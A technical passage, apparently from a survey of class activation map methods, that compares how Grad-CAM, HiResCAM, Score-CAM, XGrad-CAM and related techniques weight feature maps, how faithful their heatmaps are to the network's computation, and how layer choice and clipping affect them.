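The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so $H^c_{ij}$ is the inner sum for one cell. The HiResCAM map therefore contains the terms that the network adds to the bias to get the logit. CAM is the special case in which a channel has the same weight in every cell. Grad-CAM replaces $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ with its mean over the cells, so for this kind of network its map generally differs from the terms in the logit.

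The guarantee does not extend to earlier layers or to heads with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16's. Draelos and Carin recommend HiResCAM for sensitive uses only when a single linear layer follows the last convolution. Elsewhere a gradient can be a poor measure of what a feature contributed. Suppose a score rises with the sum of two feature values $a$ and $b$ until it reaches 1, and then stays there:

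$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, a small change in either does not change the score, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps are blank. Yet setting both features to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

HiResCAM's guarantee, like CAM's, covers cells, not pixels. If the formula is applied directly to pixels, it becomes gradient times input, an older method whose maps Draelos and Carin consider too noisy to distinguish between classes.

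### Larger, smoother and less accurate

To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin built networks on which the methods can give different maps. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added a convolutional layer with 512 channels, and replaced the pooling with one linear layer that takes every cell as input. They trained both networks on 7,087 PASCAL VOC photographs, using only image-level labels, and made maps for the 1,449 validation photographs.

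The first measure was the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations the model used. The distance was zero in every class for HiResCAM. For Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes on the DenseNet.

HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition. The proof equates the locations the model used with the terms of the logit, and HiResCAM computes those terms, so the measurement compares the map with itself. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging changes the maps of trained networks in every class, and much more in some classes than in others. But they don't measure how often a map would lead a user to a wrong conclusion, since a distance of 1 could come from a slightly wider blob or from a bright patch in the wrong place.

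The second measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap between a thresholded map and a human-drawn object mask, divided by the total area they cover. Draelos and Carin chose the best threshold for each method, class and network. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%; on the DenseNet, they scored 29.4% and 28.9%.

Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, therefore matched the objects slightly better overall, but the results varied by class. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM was ahead by 8 points for sofas and 6 for people, while HiResCAM was ahead for trains, dogs and birds. Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of an explanation, yet they use HiResCAM's low IoU as evidence that these two networks rely partly on backgrounds and related objects. They may be right, but a coarse grid also lowers IoU, as does a classifier that needs only part of an object, such as a dog's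 face.

They then asked 42 crowd workers to compare the ResNet's maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. The workers saw the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements. Workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as smoother in all 20 classes, bigger in 16 and more focused in 18. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% HiResCAM's. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM.

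The workers were judging plausibility, and they mostly preferred the map that departs from the network's computation. That is a good reason to use Grad-CAM for outlining objects, but it is a danger when checking a classifier, because averaging can hide that the network used only a small part of the object or something beside it. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" covers just the plant, while the HiResCAM map also covers other parts of the picture. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off more generally in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM make explanations smoother by replacing the network with a surrogate model, and they measure the loss of faithfulness as an "explanation gap".

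Averaging doesn't always make a map more plausible. Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a network that had used the right part of the scan. These are individual examples, though, and marking the expected organ doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

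### A network with a blind strip

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM's gradient averaging on networks in which part of the picture cannot affect any score. A faithful heatmap must be dark in that part, whatever the picture shows.

They began with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one linear layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled grid to the linear layer are zero. All other weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any position satisfies

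$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling and $h' \times w'$ is its size afterwards. The last factor, $\lVert m\rVert_2$, is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the patch under the filter, so it is zero only if the patch is black. The bound is therefore positive wherever the patch contains a non-black pixel, including in the half of the picture that has no connection to the score.

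Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's entire feature map by the channel's average gradient, even though that average depends only on the weights for the upper half. In a random network these averages are as likely to be positive as negative, and so is the sum of the weighted feature maps in any given cell. The ReLU removes the negative outcomes, which makes the expected value positive when it would otherwise be zero. The theorem therefore implies only that cutting the connections fails to darken the disconnected half, not that Grad-CAM favours it.

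The theorem covers random weights and a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks often stay close to their random starting weights during training. They also trained a more realistic network to check the result. They removed the last max pooling layer from VGG-16, which left a 14 by 14 grid before the fully connected layers, and fixed the weights from the bottom nine rows of this grid at zero throughout training on ImageNet.

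The receptive fields of the cells in the top five rows extend well down the image, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, lie outside all of them and cannot affect any score. The network's top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut, and its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss was small because objects in ImageNet images tend to be near the centre.

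A map might be dark in the bottom strip because nothing interesting is there, so they made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the strip and another above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The seam makes these pictures unrealistic. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other, then cropped the picture so that one lay mostly in the blind strip.

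They measured how much of each enlarged map $\Lambda$ fell in the strip with a ratio of L2 norms:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100. Every method in it except HiResCAM assigns one weight to each channel, though they compute the weights differently. The row for Opti-CAM comes from a later version by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

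| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is the square root of the strip's share of the map's summed squared values, times 100, rather than a percentage of the map's brightness. A uniform map would score 49, since the strip covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its summed squared values in the strip. Grad-CAM was therefore much darker there than a uniform map, though it should have been black. Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, did no better than a uniform map.

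The measure is also lenient because it counts only the 54 rows of pixels that cannot influence the output. But the cut removed nine of the grid's 14 rows, which cover the lower 64% of the image. A bright cell in those nine rows is an error at the level of the grid, because no later layer uses it.

HiResCAM is zero at the cut cells because no path leads from them to the score. Their gradients are therefore zero, and so is their product with any feature value, however many layers follow. Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover this network, which has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM can give wrong values elsewhere even though it is black in the strip.

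The study shows that a bright region in a Grad-CAM map does not prove that the network used that region, even when the classifier is reasonably accurate and the map looks sensible. It did not measure how wrong Grad-CAM is on an ordinary VGG-16, which has no blind strip and whose weights differ from cell to cell, but rarely as drastically as here.

### Averaging as a flat pattern

*SVD-Fusion CAM*, by Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), puts Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at two ends of a range. Write all the gradients as a matrix $G$ with one row for each of the $Z$ cells and one column for each channel. HiResCAM uses $G$ as its weights. Grad-CAM replaces every entry with the mean of its column:

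$$W_{GC} = \frac{1}{Z}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} G,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $Z$ ones. In geometric terms, this projects each column onto the uniform direction, the one in which all cells have the same value. Only the flat part of a channel's gradient pattern survives.

A singular value decomposition finds the patterns that are actually in the matrix. It writes $G$ as a sum of terms,

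$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term combines a pattern over the cells, $u_i$, with a mixture of channels, $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength. The sum of the first $k$ terms, $G_k$, is the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $G$. Grad-CAM's matrix has rank one, like $G_1$, but its pattern over the cells is flat whatever the gradients are.

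Proposition 1 of the paper connects this to faithfulness. If the feature values change by a small amount $\Delta A$, the class score changes by approximately $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. A map with weights $W$ predicts $\langle W, \Delta A\rangle$ instead. The error of this prediction is at most

$$\lVert G - W\rVert_F\,\lVert \Delta A\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squared entries. Among all weights of rank $k$ or less, $G_k$ makes this bound smallest. For Grad-CAM,

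$$\lVert G - W_{GC}\rVert_F \ge \lVert G - G_1\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i\ge 2}\sigma_i^2}.$$

To prove this, we project the columns of $G$ onto a direction $p$ of length 1, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert G\rVert_F^2 - \lVert p^{\top}G\rVert^2$. The subtracted term is at most $\sigma_1^2$, and equals $\sigma_1^2$ only if $p$ is a strongest pattern of $G$. The two sides are therefore equal only if the flat direction is a strongest pattern, as it is when average pooling follows the grid.

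In the boat example, $G$ is the single column (−1, −1, 3, 3), whose squared entries sum to 20. Its flat part is (1, 1, 1, 1), whose squared entries sum to 4, so averaging discards 80% of the total. If both sky values rose by 0.1, the boat logit would fall by 0.2, but Grad-CAM's averaged weights give a rise of 0.2. The averaged weights give the exact effect when the change is the same in every cell. The proposition compares upper bounds on the error, so Grad-CAM could still do better for a particular change. The paper's abstract states that Grad-CAM's error exceeds that of any rank-one estimate, but the proof covers only the best one.

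HiResCAM sets $W = G$, so its error is zero and no method can do better by this standard. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues nevertheless propose keeping only the first one to three terms, which concentrates the map. On their images the first term holds 30% to 35% of the summed squared gradients, and the first five hold 63% to 69%, so the method discards much of what the network computed. They compared the maps by lift, which is the share of a map's brightness inside the annotated target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. The median results for maps from a single layer were as follows.

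| | Brain tumours on MRI | PASCAL VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| Leading gradient terms only | 2.19 | 1.72 |

The truncated version has the highest lift although it departs further from the gradients than HiResCAM, so the gain is in plausibility. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the PASCAL photographs, where the annotated boxes cover 44% of the image on average, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than HiResCAM (37.8% against 34.8%), much as Draelos and Carin found. On the tumours, which cover about 3% of the image, HiResCAM had the higher IoU (14.4% against 11.8%). A diffuse map fills more of a large box, but more of its area falls outside a small tumour.

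All these differences depend on where in the network the gradients are taken. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which normally end in average pooling, but took the feature values from just before the last activation function. That function, Swish, is a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope varies with its input, so the gradients differ from cell to cell. Just after Swish, on the grid that feeds the pooling, the gradients within each channel would be equal and the three methods would produce the same map. In a network with average pooling, users can therefore avoid the averaging error by taking both the features and the gradients from that grid.

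## Other ways to weight feature maps, and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM's weights have other problems besides averaging. A gradient can be zero for a feature that the score depends on, which is called saturation. For example, the score $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ from the previous section has zero gradient when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Gradients also tend to be noisy, especially in early layers. Several methods therefore weight the feature maps in other ways, which usually takes more computation.

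### Removing a channel, or showing only its region

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, set one feature map at a time to zero and measure how far the class score drops. Writing $y^c_{\setminus k}$ for the score without channel $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}.$$

This version comes from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which notes that the original paper divided by roughly the class score. Each channel needs its own forward pass, though only through the layers after the chosen grid. For the 512 channels of VGG-16, Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image, compared with 0.021 for Grad-CAM.

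Removing a feature can detect an effect that the gradient misses. If the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ and $a$ is 2, the gradient is zero, but removing $a$ lowers the score by 1. Removing one feature at a time doesn't help in the example with two features, because either one is enough to keep the score at 1, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero, as Grad-CAM does. A network with several channels that respond to fur could behave the same way.

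Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, do roughly the reverse and show the network only the region where a channel is active. They enlarge the feature map to the size of the photograph, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the photograph by the resulting mask $H^k$. With $f^c$ for the class score, $X$ for the photograph and $X_0$ for a baseline such as a black image, the weights are

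$$s_k = f^c(X \circ H^k) - f^c(X_0), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

This takes one full forward pass per channel. On an EfficientNet, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM about eight times slower than Grad-CAM.

The second formula is a softmax over channels, so every weight is positive. If three channels change the score by 2, 0 and −2, their weights are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the channel that lowered the score still brightens the map a little. The paper is inconsistent about whether $f^c$ is a logit or a probability. If it is a probability, the scores for two channels differ by at most 1, so no channel can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and the map is much closer to a plain average of all channels.

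A channel's weight also reflects everything in the region its mask leaves visible, including what other channels respond to. A channel that responds to rust and has no effect on the "train" logit could get a large weight if the rust is on a locomotive.

Wang and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. In their example, which compares three channels, the one with the largest weight raised the class score least when only its region was visible. But Score-CAM sets its own weights by this same measure, so the example shows that the two methods disagree without showing which is right. Their main comparison, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, has a similar problem because the test resembles the procedure that sets Score-CAM's weights. When they used each map as a mask and hid half of the pixels, the class score dropped by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM.

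*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used a different test, adding or removing pixels in order of their brightness on the map. On a combined measure where higher is better, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both scored 0.40 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.35 and Score-CAM 0.34. There was little room to improve on Grad-CAM in ResNet-50, since it is exact on that network's last grid.

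Masking grid cells instead of channels needs fewer passes. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes Recipro-CAM, which keeps one cell at a time, sets the others to zero and records the class score. A 7 by 7 grid therefore takes 49 passes through the later layers, however many channels it has. With average pooling and a linear head, the logit for each cell equals that cell's contribution plus the bias, so the result is the CAM map with a constant added.

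### Sharing the credit

In the two-feature example, removing one feature suggests that neither matters, while keeping only one suggests that each is worth the whole score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, resolve this by averaging over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever feature comes first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5, and the total is correct. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, with $y(S)$ for the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $k$ is

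$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[y(S \cup \{k\}) - y(S)\big].$$

The parts in a Shapley calculation can be channels, cells or pixels. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes two methods, Shap-CAM and Shapley-CAM, that use the Shapley-based contributions of pixels to set one weight per feature map. An exact calculation needs the score for every possible subset of parts, which means about 560 trillion passes for 49 parts. Sampling random orders of $n$ parts takes far fewer passes, about $n$ per order, but gives only an estimate.

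Averaging gradients over a path, instead of taking them at one point, also splits the credit between features. Suppose $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature again gets 0.5. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms of this kind, on the grounds that plain gradients underestimate how strongly the output depends on the features. Each step along the path needs a forward and a backward pass.

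### The right total in the wrong place

Fu and colleagues derived the weights of their method, XGrad-CAM, from two requirements. Under "sensitivity", the total that a channel adds to the map must equal the drop in the score when that channel is removed. Under "conservation", the whole map must add up to the score. The two requirements conflict in the saturated example, where sensitivity requires a total of zero for each feature but conservation requires the two totals to add up to 1.

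XGrad-CAM therefore minimises the violations of both requirements, after leaving out two terms that its weights cannot easily control. The solution is an average of the gradients in which cells with larger feature values count for more:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It needs one forward and one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. On the last grid of VGG-16, its average sensitivity error was 8.5% and its average conservation error was 5.1%, compared with 31.3% and 30.3% for Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM has no sensitivity error by construction, and its conservation error was 14.5%.

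These improvements concern totals, so they are little evidence that the right cells are bright. In the boat example of the previous section, one channel had the value 2 in both sky cells and 1 in both water cells, with gradients of −1 in the sky and 3 in the water. XGrad-CAM's weight is (−2 − 2 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1/3. Ablation-CAM gives the same weight, because removing the channel lowers the logit from 2 to 0, and (2 − 0)/6 = 1/3. The resulting map is 2/3 in each sky cell and 1/3 in each water cell. These values add up to the logit of 2, whereas Grad-CAM's map added up to 6. But the sky is still twice as bright as the water, even though it lowered the "boat" logit. After rescaling for display, all three methods produce the same heatmap.

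With many channels, better weights can change the heatmap, but each channel still gets only one weight. In the blind-strip experiment, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM all highlighted the strip about as much as Grad-CAM did. Fu and colleagues also showed five people maps for 100 photographs that each contained two classes of object. The viewers named the intended class about 70% of the time with each of Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM.

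The three methods produce the same map on the last grid when average pooling and a linear head follow it. Removing channel $k$ then lowers the logit by exactly $w^c_k F^k$, and dividing this drop by the sum of the channel's values gives $w^c_k/Z$, which is Grad-CAM's weight. In the supplement to the Ablation-CAM paper, Desai (2020) reports that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM perform almost the same on ResNet-50.

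XGrad-CAM also assumes that feature values are not negative, which is true after ReLU. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to values taken before a Swish function, where positive and negative values can nearly cancel and make the method's divisor tiny. On brain tumours, its median lift was 0.65, worse than the 1 of a uniform map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues don't treat this result as evidence against XGrad-CAM in ReLU networks.

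### Weights for single cells, and weights without a class

LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each channel in each cell, namely the gradient if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

LayerCAM takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM. In the boat example, its map is 0 over the sky and 3 in each water cell, so it avoids Grad-CAM's error. Unlike HiResCAM, it drops negative gradients before adding up the channels, so a channel that counts against the class can't cancel one that counts for it. The map also doesn't add up to the logit, and in this example it totals 6 instead of 2. Saturation remains a problem because a zero gradient still gives a zero weight.

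Eigen-CAM, by Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, uses neither gradients nor the class score. It writes the feature maps as a matrix $A$ with one row per cell and one column per channel, finds the direction $v_1$ that captures the strongest pattern in this matrix, and projects the features onto it:

$$L = A v_1 = \sum_k v_{1,k} A^k.$$

Eigen-CAM takes one forward pass and gives each channel a single weight, which is the same for every class. In *CAManim* (2023), its map for "cat" highlighted the dog in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

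Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as an advantage. They added a little noise to two photographs to make VGG-16 change its prediction, and the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same while the Grad-CAM maps changed. This stability may help locate an object that the classifier has mislabelled, but it is a defect for explaining the classifier, because a map that stays the same cannot show why the prediction changed.

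The paper also reports a localisation error of 47.7% for Eigen-CAM on ImageNet with VGG-16, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM. The comparison is probably unfair, because Grad-CAM's figure counts an image as an error when the predicted class is wrong, while Eigen-CAM's appears to depend only on the bounding box.

| Method | Source of the weight | Network passes with $K$ channels | Separate weight for each cell |
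|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Ablation-CAM | Score drop without the channel | 1 forward, then $K$ through later layers | No |
| Score-CAM | Score with only the channel's region visible | About $K$ forward | No |
| Shapley weights | Average effect over all orders | $2^n$ for $n$ parts, fewer with sampling | No |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients averaged by feature value | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
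| LayerCAM | Positive gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | Strongest pattern in the features | 1 forward | No |

### Which layer to explain

The user can apply any of these methods to any convolutional layer. The last layer is the usual choice because its features are the closest to the classes, but its grid is coarse. An early layer of VGG-16 has a value for every pixel, but its channels respond to edges and colours that appear in all kinds of objects, so a single weight per channel makes little sense. For example, a channel for vertical edges is active on both a dog's leg and the fence behind it, and Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the same weight.

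Giving each cell of a feature map its own weight can separate, for example, a leg from a fence. *LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, makes maps at several layers and merges them, so that deep layers supply the rough position and earlier ones the detail. Englebert and colleagues found that such maps gain resolution but pick up some noise from the gradients. XGrad-CAM's approximation is also less accurate in early layers, because the terms it omits are small in the last layers but large in the first ones.

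Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested combining layers on 859 MRI slices with brain tumours. They merged an 8 by 8 map from the deepest layer with a 30 by 30 map from an earlier one, and counted how often the brightest point lay inside the tumour. Merging lowered this rate from 20.5% to 18.7% with one weight per channel, but raised it from 25.8% to 43.3% with separate weights for each cell.

They choose layers by grid size instead of depth, since many consecutive layers share the same grid and merging those adds no detail. Their rule starts from the number of cells that the target occupies. If it covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image, then on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells it occupies about

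$$n = \rho H W$$

cells. When $n$ is below about four, they recommend adding a finer layer. On a 7 by 7 grid this means targets smaller than about 8% of the image.

The case for requiring a target to cover four cells is mainly empirical. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ask for a target at least two cells wide and two cells high because the brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell. A small target can fall between two centres, and then no weighting can put the brightest point inside it. But centres are one cell apart, so any target at least one cell wide and high already contains one.

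The table compares their merged maps with HiResCAM maps from the deepest layer. The cell counts follow from the formula, with an 8 by 8 grid for the MRI scans and a 7 by 7 grid for the PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Images | Target's share of image | Average number of cells | Lift, merged layers | Lift, HiResCAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | under 5% | 1.2 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 15.8% |
| Brain MRI | 5–10% | 4.3 | 3.76 | 3.48 | 8.1% |
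| Brain MRI | 10–20% | 8.0 | 2.99 | 2.80 | 7.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | under 5% | 1.2 | 6.22 | 5.57 | 11.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 5–10% | 3.6 | 4.95 | 4.10 | 20.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 10–20% | 7.4 | 3.45 | 3.07 | 12.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 20–35% | 13.3 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 7.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | over 35% | 31.3 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 4.5% |

The gains are larger for small targets, but there is no sudden change at four cells. These gains also reflect both merging and the different gradient weights. To isolate merging, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared their method with and without the finer layer. On PASCAL VOC, merging raised the share of heatmaps with their brightest point inside the object's box by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, and by 1 point for those covering more than 35%. The gain shrank as objects got larger but never turned negative.

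The transition also appeared in two other measures, IoU and the share of the map's brightness inside the box. Merging made both slightly worse over all the PASCAL photographs. As the researchers limited the set to smaller and smaller objects, merging began to improve both measures when the average object covered between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 to 4.5 cells. This matches the predicted number, although the geometric argument was about the brightest point, not these measures. The MRI results fit the prediction less well, because merging slightly lowered the average share of brightness inside tumours even though they cover only about two cells on average.

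Pituitary tumours show the limits of a coarse grid most clearly. They cover 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells. The brightest point was inside the tumour in 1.3% of these slices for Grad-CAM, 7.3% for the single-layer version of the new method, and 27.7% for the merged maps. Size in cells does not fully determine the match, however. Gliomas occupy 2.5 cells and meningiomas 3.0, but the merged maps' brightest point was inside the tumour in 24% of glioma slices and 75% of meningioma slices. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use changes in the tissue around a glioma, which a faithful map would have to show. The four-cell rule helps a map point at a target of known size, but the evidence the model uses may be a different size.

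### What enlargement adds

Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cell values. If a pixel lies a fraction $u$ of the way across and $v$ of the way down between four cell centres, its value is

$$(1-u)(1-v)M_{00} + u(1-v)M_{10} + (1-u)v\,M_{01} + uv\,M_{11}.$$

The four weights depend only on the pixel's position, not on the photograph or the network, so the enlarged map contains no more information about the model than the original grid.

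If a cell with the value 1 has a neighbour with the value 0, and their centres are 32 pixels apart, linear interpolation makes the map fall by 1/32 per pixel between them. A threshold of 0.5 puts the outline 16 pixels from the bright centre, and a threshold of 0.2 puts it 25.6 pixels away, regardless of where the animal's edge is. Another interpolation formula would draw a different curve from the same two numbers. An outline that follows the animal's back is therefore no evidence that the network detected the back's shape. Displaying the 49 cells as plain squares would give the same information without suggesting extra precision.

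To get finer detail from the network itself, Englebert and colleagues start with the deepest map, then repeatedly enlarge it and multiply it by a map from an earlier layer. Before each multiplication, they divide the earlier map by its average within each block. The coarse map therefore largely determines how bright a block is, and the earlier features determine how that brightness is distributed inside it. The resulting outlines come from the network's features, but early features respond to edges whether or not those edges matter for the class. A sharp outline around a dog may show where the picture has edges, even if the classifier relied mainly on the fur inside the outline.

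## Positive and negative evidence, and what clipping removes

A logit is a sum of positive and negative terms, but most published heatmaps show only positive values. Methods clip negative numbers, or replace them with zero, in the gradients, the channel weights, or the finished map. The earlier four-cell example, whose two channels have weights of 1 and −1 for "dog", shows that the choice of where to clip matters.

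| Dog map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Finished map clipped | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights clipped | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Standard Grad-CAM clips the finished map. In cell 2 of the dog map, channel 1 contributes 2 and channel 2 contributes −3, and ReLU sets their sum of −1 to 0. Clipping the weights instead removes channel 2 before the sum, so cell 2 gets 2. Neither clipped map averages to the dog logit of 0.25. Clipping the weights also makes the maps less specific to a class. The cat weights of −1 and 2 become 0 and 2, so cell 2 gets 6 for "cat". The cell is now bright for both animals, although its signed values are −1 for "dog" and 4 for "cat".

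When average pooling follows the grid, a channel's gradients are all equal, so clipping the gradients has the same effect as clipping the weights. The effects differ in a network like the original VGG-16, where a channel's gradients can vary from cell to cell. Suppose they are −3, −3, 1 and 1 in four cells. Their average is −1, so Grad-CAM subtracts the channel's feature map. Clipping the weights would remove the channel from the heatmap. Clipping the gradients first leaves 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the channel brightens the heatmap wherever it is active, including the two cells where it lowered the score. This may be one reason Grad-CAM++, which clips gradients, highlighted the blind strip more than Grad-CAM did.

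### Why clipping helps to outline objects

Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue for clipping the weights. Subtracting a channel sharpens an outline only if the channel responds to the background. To check whether negatively weighted channels do, they made one map from the channels with positive weights and another from those with negative weights, and measured what fraction of each map's active area lay inside the object's bounding box. The distributions of this fraction were almost identical for the two kinds of map, both on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird photographs.

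In their illustration, a channel that responds to cats' bodies has a negative weight for "dog". The channel also responds to dogs' bodies because they look similar, so subtracting it removes the body from the dog map and leaves mainly the head. Clipping the weight restores the body and improves the outline, but it hides the fact that the channel lowered the dog logit.

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) measured the effect of clipping. They gave trained classifiers a second head, which learns a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, partly so that the sign of a weight would clearly mean evidence for or against that class. They then clipped the negative weights before drawing the maps. With CAM, clipping raised the share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a good enough box from 39.8% to 49.4% on ResNet-50 and from 40.1% to 43.1% on VGG-16. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50,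 the share fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.3%. Oh and Noh call the maps signed, although clipping has removed all the negative weights.

Clipping is also used in models that combine images and text. *DEX-AR* (2026) clips the gradients of attention weights, which control how much such a model uses each part of the picture. This raised plausibility, measured as overlap with the annotated objects, from 24.5% to 33.1% for LLaVA, but by only 2 points for Florence-2 and 0.65 points for PaliGemma.

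### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem. When a photograph shows several dogs, or when different channels respond to different parts of one dog, a channel that is active in only a few cells gets a small average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight. In the paper's example, the grid has 80 cells, and three channels are active in 15, 4 and 2 of them, with a gradient of 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives these channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so whatever the third channel detected almost disappears from the map.

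Grad-CAM++ therefore gives every gradient its own coefficient $q$, and it uses only positive gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} q^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^{kc}_{ij}), \qquad q^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{(g^{kc}_{ij})^2}{2(g^{kc}_{ij})^2 + (g^{kc}_{ij})^3\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}},$$

where $g^{kc}_{ij}$ is the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$. (The paper takes the exponential of the logit as its score, which only multiplies the whole map by a constant.) The rest is the same as in Grad-CAM, including the final ReLU.

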